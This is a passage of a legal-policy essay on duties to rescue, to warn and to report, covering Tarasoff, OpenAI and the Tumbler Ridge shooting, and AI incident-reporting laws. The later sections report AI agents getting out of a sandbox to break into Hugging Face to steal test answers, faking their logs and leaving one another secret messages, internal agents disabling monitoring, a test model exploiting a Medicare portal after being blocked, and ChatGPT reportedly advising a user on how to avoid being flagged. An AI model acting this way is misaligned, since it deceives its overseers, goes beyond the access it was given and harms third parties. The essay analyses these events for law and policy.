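- **France** allows up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000 under article 223-6 of its Penal Code. The article applies to anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril, either directly or by calling for help, when this would put nobody at risk. The maximum rises to seven years and €100,000 if the victim is under fifteen.

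Vermont passed its duty-to-rescue law in the late 1960s, and prosecutions have been extremely rare. In *State v. Joyce* (1981), the state's supreme court held that the law doesn't require bystanders to break up a fight, because doing so would endanger them. The duty is legally enforceable, but with a $100 fine and so few prosecutions, it probably hasn't changed how people in Vermont behave.

European courts do convict people of failing to help. In 2016 an elderly man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, and cameras recorded customers walking past him to use the cash machines. A German court fined three of them between €2,400 and €3,600 the next year. The man had died, but medical evidence suggested that earlier help would not have saved him. That would probably have defeated a claim for damages, since a claimant has to show that the failure to help caused the loss, but it was no defence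 to the criminal charge, because the crime is the failure to help. French courts have convicted doctors who refused to attend an emergency. French investigators also investigated photographers for the offence after Princess Diana's fatal crash in 1997, though judges dismissed that case two years later.

Two further provisions concern warnings more directly. Article 223-6 also punishes anyone who deliberately fails to prevent a serious attack on a person when they could do so by acting immediately and without risk. Under Section 138 of the German code, anyone who learns credibly of a planned murder and fails to tell the authorities or the intended victim while it can still be stopped faces up to five years in prison. Countries with ordinary liberal constitutions have therefore held complete strangers to a duty to warn, which shows that such a duty is workable as law but not that it is justified.

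### Hyman's count of rescues

The need for any of these laws depends partly on what people do without them. In *Rescue Without Law* (2006), the law professor David Hyman searched news reports, court cases, records of awards for heroism and other sources for rescues and failures to rescue in the United States. He found an average of 1.6 documented cases a year in which someone failed to carry out a safe rescue, compared with at least 946 safe rescues and 243 dangerous ones a year, or about 740 rescues for every failure. At least 65 times as many Americans died attempting a rescue as died because of a documented failure to attempt one.

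The figures are good evidence against the idea that Americans routinely watch each other drown because the law lets them. They are weaker evidence about the true ratio of rescues to failures to help, because a rescue leaves a grateful survivor and often gets into the newspaper, while a failure to help may have no witness. Hyman's count of failures could therefore be far too low, and nobody knows how many chances to help there were in total.

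His result is even harder to extend to companies. His rescuers were mostly individuals who could see the person in trouble. When a company reads a worrying conversation, its staff don't see the person in danger, and it has lawyers, a reputation and a privacy policy to consider.

### Tarasoff

The main American precedent for a duty to warn about someone else's violence comes from California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that Poddar should be confined and told the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

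Her parents sued the university, the clinicians and the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim when the therapist determines, or should have determined by the standards of the profession, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

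Tarasoff had never been the psychologist's patient, so the court based his duty to her on his relationship with Poddar. The common law already made hospitals responsible for controlling dangerous patients, and required doctors to warn people close to a patient with a contagious disease. The court thought that a relationship with the dangerous person was enough to create a duty. It also thought that the public interest in safety outweighed the patient's confidentiality, and the majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It dismissed the claim against the police because knowing about the threat was not enough without such a relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

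The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence. The majority replied that therapists need only use the skill normal in their profession, and that the therapists in this case had predicted violence correctly. Justice Mosk agreed that these therapists could be liable, because they had concluded that Poddar was dangerous, but he would not have extended the duty to therapists who merely should have concluded this. His distinction is useful for AI companies, which may know of a danger or only have data from which they could have discovered it.

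California later limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A 1985 statute then restricted therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Lior (2026) explains in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that therapists can now satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

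By Lior's count, 29 US states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit it but don't require it, and four do neither. Texas, for example, allows a therapist to tell the police about a threat, but in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999) its supreme court refused to make therapists liable for staying silent.

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates as states adopted, at different times, laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients. He found that these mandatory duties were associated with about 5% more homicides, possibly because patients stop confiding in therapists who might report them, or because therapists avoid treating violent people. A single study of this type cannot rule out that other differences between the states explain the result, but it is a reason not to assume that compulsory warnings save lives on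 balance.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts for violent content in June 2025 but had not told the police.

The company's statements establish part of what it knew. It has confirmed that it identified and closed the account, and that she went on to use a second one. Its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not believed the case met its threshold for a report, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims*. That threshold required credible and imminent planning.

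The rest is in dispute. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that its safety team recommended telling the police, and that its leaders vetoed this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports these claims and a partial denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs blame for the decision, was involved.

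Sources also disagree about how specific the conversations were. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that conversations on the first account discussed attacking a famous shopping mall, and that ChatGPT later advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged. OpenAI's lawyers say none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

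OpenAI's threshold required the danger to be imminent, which California's statute on therapists does not, but unlike the statute it did not require an identifiable victim. Requiring imminence excludes many attacks that someone plans slowly, although a warning gives the police the most time to prevent those. It is uncertain what the police would have done with a report eight months before the shooting, and the plaintiffs will have to prove that a report then would probably have made a difference.

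The mother of a badly injured girl filed the first lawsuit in March, in British Columbia's Supreme Court. Seven more suits, for negligence and for supplying a defective product, followed in April in federal court in San Francisco, according to Michigan Public (2026). Another 30 came in September, which British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then filed its own suit, seeking both damages for costs such as a replacement school and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

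OpenAI has made changes without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The company told Global News that it had strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats and how it detects people who return after a ban. The Government of British Columbia (2026) complained that the company's commitments had yet to lead to meaningful action for the people most affected. Because these policies are voluntary, OpenAI can also weaken them.

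### Would tort law reach OpenAI?

By November OpenAI faced 41 suits before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in San Francisco, and it asked her to dismiss them all. The company argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so the *Tarasoff* duty does not apply, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product that could be defective (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company also claims conversations with AI deserve the constitutional protection that books and video games receive. That argument is a stronger defence against the complaint about what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar than against the complaint about what OpenAI failed to tell the police.

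OpenAI is right that it isn't a therapist, but it could still have a duty, because the court in *Tarasoff* extended existing duties to a new relationship. A court might extend them again because OpenAI could read everything its user wrote, and she was apparently discussing her mental health with its product. On the other hand, the company had made no diagnosis, and its only power over her was to close her account, which she got round by opening another. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that unlicensed church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. If people who counsel someone face to face have no such duty, a software company can fairly argue that it has none either.

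The argument for a duty based on an undertaking looks even weaker. OpenAI was monitoring conversations and had a policy of reporting some of them to the police, but in 2025 the people of Tumbler Ridge were not relying on that policy and probably didn't know about it. OpenAI has since told Canadian officials that it now escalates threats more effectively, so a victim of a future attack could argue that the authorities relied on that statement.

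The plaintiffs' best argument is that OpenAI helped create the risk. In their March complaint, they allege that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar "information, guidance and assistance" in planning the attack, according to The Logic. If that is true, the no-duty rule does not apply. An American court accepted similar reasoning in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. According to Fathom, an AI policy group, the court let a negligence claim go ahead on the basis that the developers knew of their chatbot's dangers and created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. But the plaintiffs still have to link ChatGPT's answers to the shooting. Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT had fallen to about three messages a day from November 2025, which may help OpenAI.

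The law of British Columbia may govern instead. OpenAI argued in September that British Columbia's courts are "best suited" to deal with the province's law and public policy (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It isn't clear that Canadian law would favour the company. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that party hosts owe no duty to someone a drunken guest injures on the way home. But it described three situations in which a positive duty to act may arise, including where a defendant runs a business with implied responsibilities to the public. Whether a chatbot company is such a business is an open question.

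Corley had not ruled on the duty to warn by early December, but the lawsuits had already forced OpenAI to disclose information. In September, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). On 3 December, Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep most of that material sealed and ordered the parties to file it publicly, with any instructions for making weapons removed. She gave weight to the public's right to see court records and noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026).

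Other cases would test the duty under different facts. In one, a woman says she reported a ChatGPT user to OpenAI as a danger to her, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested him for bomb threats and assault, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her position is much closer to Tatiana Tarasoff's than the Tumbler Ridge victims' is, because OpenAI knew who was at risk.

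### Should AI companies have a duty to warn?

Lior argues that AI companies should have a duty to warn, at least in a narrow form. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional promise of confidentiality, whereas an AI company has made a much weaker promise, or none. Most chatbot companies already run software that flags dangerous conversations. A duty to warn would also let courts ask the familiar question of whether people at the company acted reasonably, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or explaining why it gave a particular answer.

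The first difficulty is that violence is hard to predict. Even psychiatrists are not very good at it, and a content moderator reading a transcript has less training and has never met the user. The problem is worse because attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software that flags 90% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. If the company had to report every flag, more than 99.9% of its reports would be wrong, and the police would soon stop reading them.

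Human review could greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If reviewers dismissed 99% of them and kept all the real cases, the police would receive about 1,090 reports, of which 90 would be genuine. Few police forces would ignore a list in which about one person in twelve was a future killer. Real reviewers will do worse than this, but the calculation shows that false alarms are a much weaker objection to reporting cases that trained staff have read and judged credible than to reporting everything the software flags. The plaintiffs say that trained staff had read and judged the Tumbler Ridge case credible.

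Privacy is harder to deal with. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a company liable for missing a threat has a reason to read more of what they write. A wrong report could bring armed police to the home of someone writing a novel. Lior suggests that companies deny staff access to conversations unless software flags them. This would help, though users would still have to trust the company's settings. Some would move to a model that runs on their own computer, where nobody could flag anything, and the possible effect Edwards found among therapists' patients might recur.

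Limiting the duty to what a company actually knows would reduce the pressure to search, but it would also give companies a reason not to look, since they would never have to report what they had not found. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. American law already imposes a similar duty on online services, which must notify a national clearinghouse of any child sexual abuse material they become aware of. Large services can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The statute does not require services to search for the material, though many do so voluntarily. The comparison is imperfect because an illegal image is usually recognisable, whereas a violent message may be a threat, a joke or a story.

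The case is therefore strongest for a duty that begins when a human reviewer concludes that a threat is serious and credible, and that the company can satisfy by telling the police. The duty should apply even if the attack is not imminent. If the company had not contributed to the danger, even this duty would be hard to justify under the non-interference thesis. But it could be supported by Valentini's view that bystanders sometimes carry out the state's duty to protect people.

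Most of these objections carry little weight when the danger comes from a developer's own model. If a model has broken into a network, the developer can report what happened without predicting what a person will do, and usually without disclosing users' private conversations.

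## The Hugging Face intrusion and the laws that require incident reports

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The test used agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI meant them to have no internet access, but some got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California later alleged in a complaint against OpenAI that about 700 agents were involved and that the attack lasted about two and a half days.

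Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not make the connection until days after Hugging Face shut the intrusion down. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI also notified the European Union's AI regulator. California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

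### The European Union's duty

Laws that require developers to report AI incidents are new. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that these companies must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office, along with possible corrective measures.

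The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office began enforcing it only on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). That was about two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack, so the Commission could probably punish a failure to report the attack only if the failure continued into August.

The Act counts an event as a serious incident if an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes, which Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* lists:

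- A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
- Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption.
- Someone breaches duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
- Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The first two clearly don't fit the Hugging Face attack. The third might, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. It would matter whether the agents copied data about Hugging Face's European users, and KQED reported in July that this was still unclear. The fourth depends on whether breaking into a company's servers counts as harming its property, and whether the cost of investigating and repairing the damage makes that harm serious.

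The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes a report look more clearly due. The Code is a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the Act, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. It turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
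- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties.

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so under the Code its first report was due by 26 July. The Code cannot widen the Act's definition of a serious incident, which doesn't mention cyberattacks, but the Code's drafters evidently thought a cyberattack could be one.

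*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, October 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording allows a similar event to escape the reporting requirement in at least two ways.

One is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI had already released one of the two models behind the attack. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that the whole event fell outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could reasonably reply that the test lost its exemption when it reached a real company's servers. But OpenAI never intended a real-world test, and no court has decided the point.

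The other is that the definition depends on the outcome. If the agents had broken into Hugging Face and found nothing worth taking, OpenAI would have lost control of its models in the same way, but the event might have caused none of the four harms. The Code also uses the wider category of a "near miss", which companies should consider when they reassess their own risks but don't have to report, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

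Companies sometimes report more than they must. Hennis describes a separate report that OpenAI made to the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and filled with messages. He doubts that the incident met the Act's definition. He points out that OpenAI had just promised to disclose more, so a narrow reading would have been awkward, and that the Code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before they said anything in public, but the Commission has not revealed when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

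### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists its contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. State officials may share the report with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the public has no right to see it.

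Whether the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident is a harder question than it sounds. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the statute's four categories. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack caused nothing of the kind. The fourth category has three elements, all of which must be present:

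- The model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- It happens in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that the agents had deceived anyone, because the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. In August the research nonprofit METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local (2026). These findings make deception much more likely, because faking logs is a direct way to deceive a monitoring system.

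The second element is probably present too. SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The third element is the most difficult. A California Assembly committee summarised a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think that a break-in with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of that. One could reply that the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and this incident involved both. But the statute doesn't specify what the risk must have "increased" from, and someone who already expected models to behave like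 this would have little reason to raise their estimate of the risk after the attack.

The state took the narrow view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings about two weeks later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

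Arnold and Llerena object to the fourth category on a more basic ground: a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the danger has grown, until somebody has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. It would be better to base the duty on facts that a developer can establish from its logs within a day or two, such as whether a model entered another organisation's systems without permission. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack and the incidents Merken and Scarcella mention, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

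State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 listed a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt. But an incident counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument about that bill.

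### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was not yet in force in July. Once it is, developers will send their 72-hour reports to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. National Law Review explains that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company can't delay the deadline by keeping its investigation open, but it can amend its report later. Like California, New York also requires a warning within 24 hours about imminent danger, but the warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae (2026).

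But New York's law and a similar one in Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's. If the Hugging Face attack happened again in 2027, OpenAI would have less time to report it but could still argue, on the same grounds, that it didn't have to.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment | Specified kinds of actual harm, or deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California |
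| **Clock** | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Recipient** | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | DIGIT; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
| **Enforcer** | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
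| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers |

If a developer's model attacks a company, none of these duties requires the developer to tell that company. The argument from risk creation most strongly supports reporting to the victim, yet the legislatures have created only duties to report to the state. Such reports can help victims if officials pass on what they learn, but victims cannot count on this, and under the RAISE Act they cannot sue a developer for failing to report.

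Hugging Face may have had clearer legal duties than OpenAI did. State data breach laws apply to any company that suffers a breach, as Merken and Scarcella point out, so if the agents had taken users' personal information, Hugging Face would have had to notify those users.

### How a regulator would find out

A company that wants to hide an incident has a good chance of succeeding, because the regulator usually relies on reports from the same developer it would punish for not reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

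GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and victims, as well as from the developers. California and New York also let members of the public report suspected incidents. But a victim may see only that an automated attacker has entered its network, and may need the developer's records to find out whose model it was. This is one reason GovAI wants governments to require more reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers. An incident that stays within the developer's own systems has no outside victim to report it.

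A voluntary investigation also may not answer the questions a regulator would ask. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, looked into the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had responded properly to what it knew. An official would have to examine this to prove that a report was late, because a reporting deadline runs from when the company knew enough.

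A developer may not know that an incident has happened, and a duty to report the incidents it discovers does not cover undiscovered ones. According to California's complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

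### How much the fines deter

The effect of a fine depends on its size and on the chance of having to pay it. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught hiding an incident, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Three percent of that is $600 million, and a 10% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $60 million. These figures are somewhat too high, because annualised revenue scales up a short recent period to a year, whereas the Act uses turnover for the whole preceding financial year. For a company that grew quickly during 2025, that turnover would be lower. If it were a third lower, the maximum fine would be $400 million and the expected cost $40 million.

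Suppose that reporting an incident would cost the company $10 million in legal fees, lost customers and delays. With a $1 million cap, the fine could never make reporting worthwhile, even if the regulator were certain to find out about the incident. (With annualized revenue of $20 billion, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.) With a $400 million maximum, a company that expected the full fine would save money on average by reporting whenever its chance of getting caught was above 2.5%.

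Vague definitions weaken all of these threats. If a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the incident and a 25% chance of then persuading a court that the company had to report it, the company faces a 2.5% chance of a fine. The expected cost under the American cap falls to $25,000. A clearer definition would raise that figure without a higher maximum fine. The EU's advantage also depends on the Commission's willingness to impose very large fines, and regulators seldom start with the maximum. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thinks companies have more to fear from an order to stop using a system until they can prove it complies.

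The calculation counts only the fine. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack even though the California fine for staying silent was probably zero. It may have acted on principle, or it may have expected to be found out, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. If an incident had no victim, a developer would not have that second reason to report it, so the fine matters most for incidents the regulator is least likely to discover.

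### California's lawsuit

The main enforcement action over the attack relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. His office announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He had subpoenaed the company in late September, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had announced another subpoena in August.

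Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a large number of people. Both claims mostly concern negative duties, which a libertarian could support enforcing, at least where OpenAI had defrauded its customers or harmed a third party. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so a prosecutor could in principle use it against a company that failed to file a report required by SB 53.

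The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be about $400,000. Courts can count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, and the total could then be far higher. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to take away any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. These remedies probably matter more than the penalties. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

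The European Commission has been slower to act in public. It confirmed in September that it was examining OpenAI's report about the German wiki, but had announced no enforcement step by September 8, according to Hennis. New York announced an AI enforcement unit in November, six weeks before its law takes effect.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. The attorney general's office knew about the 80 incidents because OpenAI had disclosed them. A rival that had looked less carefully, or disclosed less, would have given the state less material for a lawsuit. That is no reason to drop the case if the allegations about deception are true, but other developers will have noticed that disclosing incidents can help the state sue them.

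### The incentive not to look

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main basis for holding developers liable, but warns that the threat of liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, a plaintiff can later use the result as evidence in court. If the developer never runs the test, the plaintiff has to prove that a reasonable company would have run it and that the test would have prevented the harm. This problem matters more for AI than for older products because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

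Reporting duties can weaken a developer's incentive to monitor for incidents. Under SB 53, the reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have fewer deadlines to meet. The RAISE Act's reasonable-belief test is stricter, but it still depends on which facts the company has learned.

Protecting whistleblowers is one answer. The AI Office runs an inbox through which employees and contractors can report a developer and answer follow-up questions anonymously. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers (2026), but the RAISE Act does not, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An engineer can reveal an incident that the company has hidden, and may also be able to reveal that managers cancelled a test because they feared what it would find. But an engineer cannot report an incident that nobody at the company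 noticed.

Leniency for companies that report promptly would make honesty less risky. GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbors", which would give developers some legal protection when they come forward early. Similarly, in American aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. That protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations, and a safe harbor for AI would need similar limits. Otherwise, a developer could run reckless tests and avoid penalties by reporting each one. Victims could still sue, because a regulator's promise would not bind them.

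The third answer is to punish concealment more heavily than the incident. New York's law allows penalties for certain misleading statements as well as for missing reports, and a separate fine of $1,000 a day for some false or missing filings. Those sums are small for a large developer. If reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million, and it had a 5% chance of being caught if it concealed the incident, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper on average.

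These measures work much better together. If a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $2 million, the necessary fine would fall to $40 million. If protection for whistleblowers then raised the chance of getting caught from 5% to 25%, a fine of just over $8 million would be enough. Regulators often impose penalties of that size on large companies, although it is still well above the caps in California and New York. The possibility that an employee will speak up also gives the company a reason to report quickly, so that it can get leniency before somebody else tells the regulator.

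None of this makes a company look for incidents. If anything, heavy fines for concealment give it another reason to avoid finding something it would have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a developer can't avoid reporting by skipping the assessment or doing it badly. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, so that the most careful company doesn't attract all the blame. GovAI proposes specifying which data developers have to keep and requiring independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.

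Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion from tort law. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly before anyone gets hurt. A state that adopts this solution needs a right to examine the models as well as to demand reports. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the EU a right to examine models.

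## Notice demanded without a statute in Australia and the United States

In 2026, neither Australia nor the US federal government had a general law requiring AI developers to report what their models had done. Both governments demanded notice anyway after AI agents misused government websites. Australia promised to legislate, while the White House declared that a duty to report already existed.

### The Medicare breach

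In June 2026 OpenAI was internally testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some requests, so the model found a flaw that let it send instructions to the server without a password. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

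Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The main dates, in Australian time, are:

- **19 June:** The agent gets into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
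- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

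The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second delay. If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had applied, and OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on 12 August, its notice would have arrived 26 days earlier. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explains why a full account took time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI has since conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

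The government was slow too. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent got in, including five days after OpenAI's email. A law that requires a report within hours achieves little if the report goes to a mailbox that staff check once a day.

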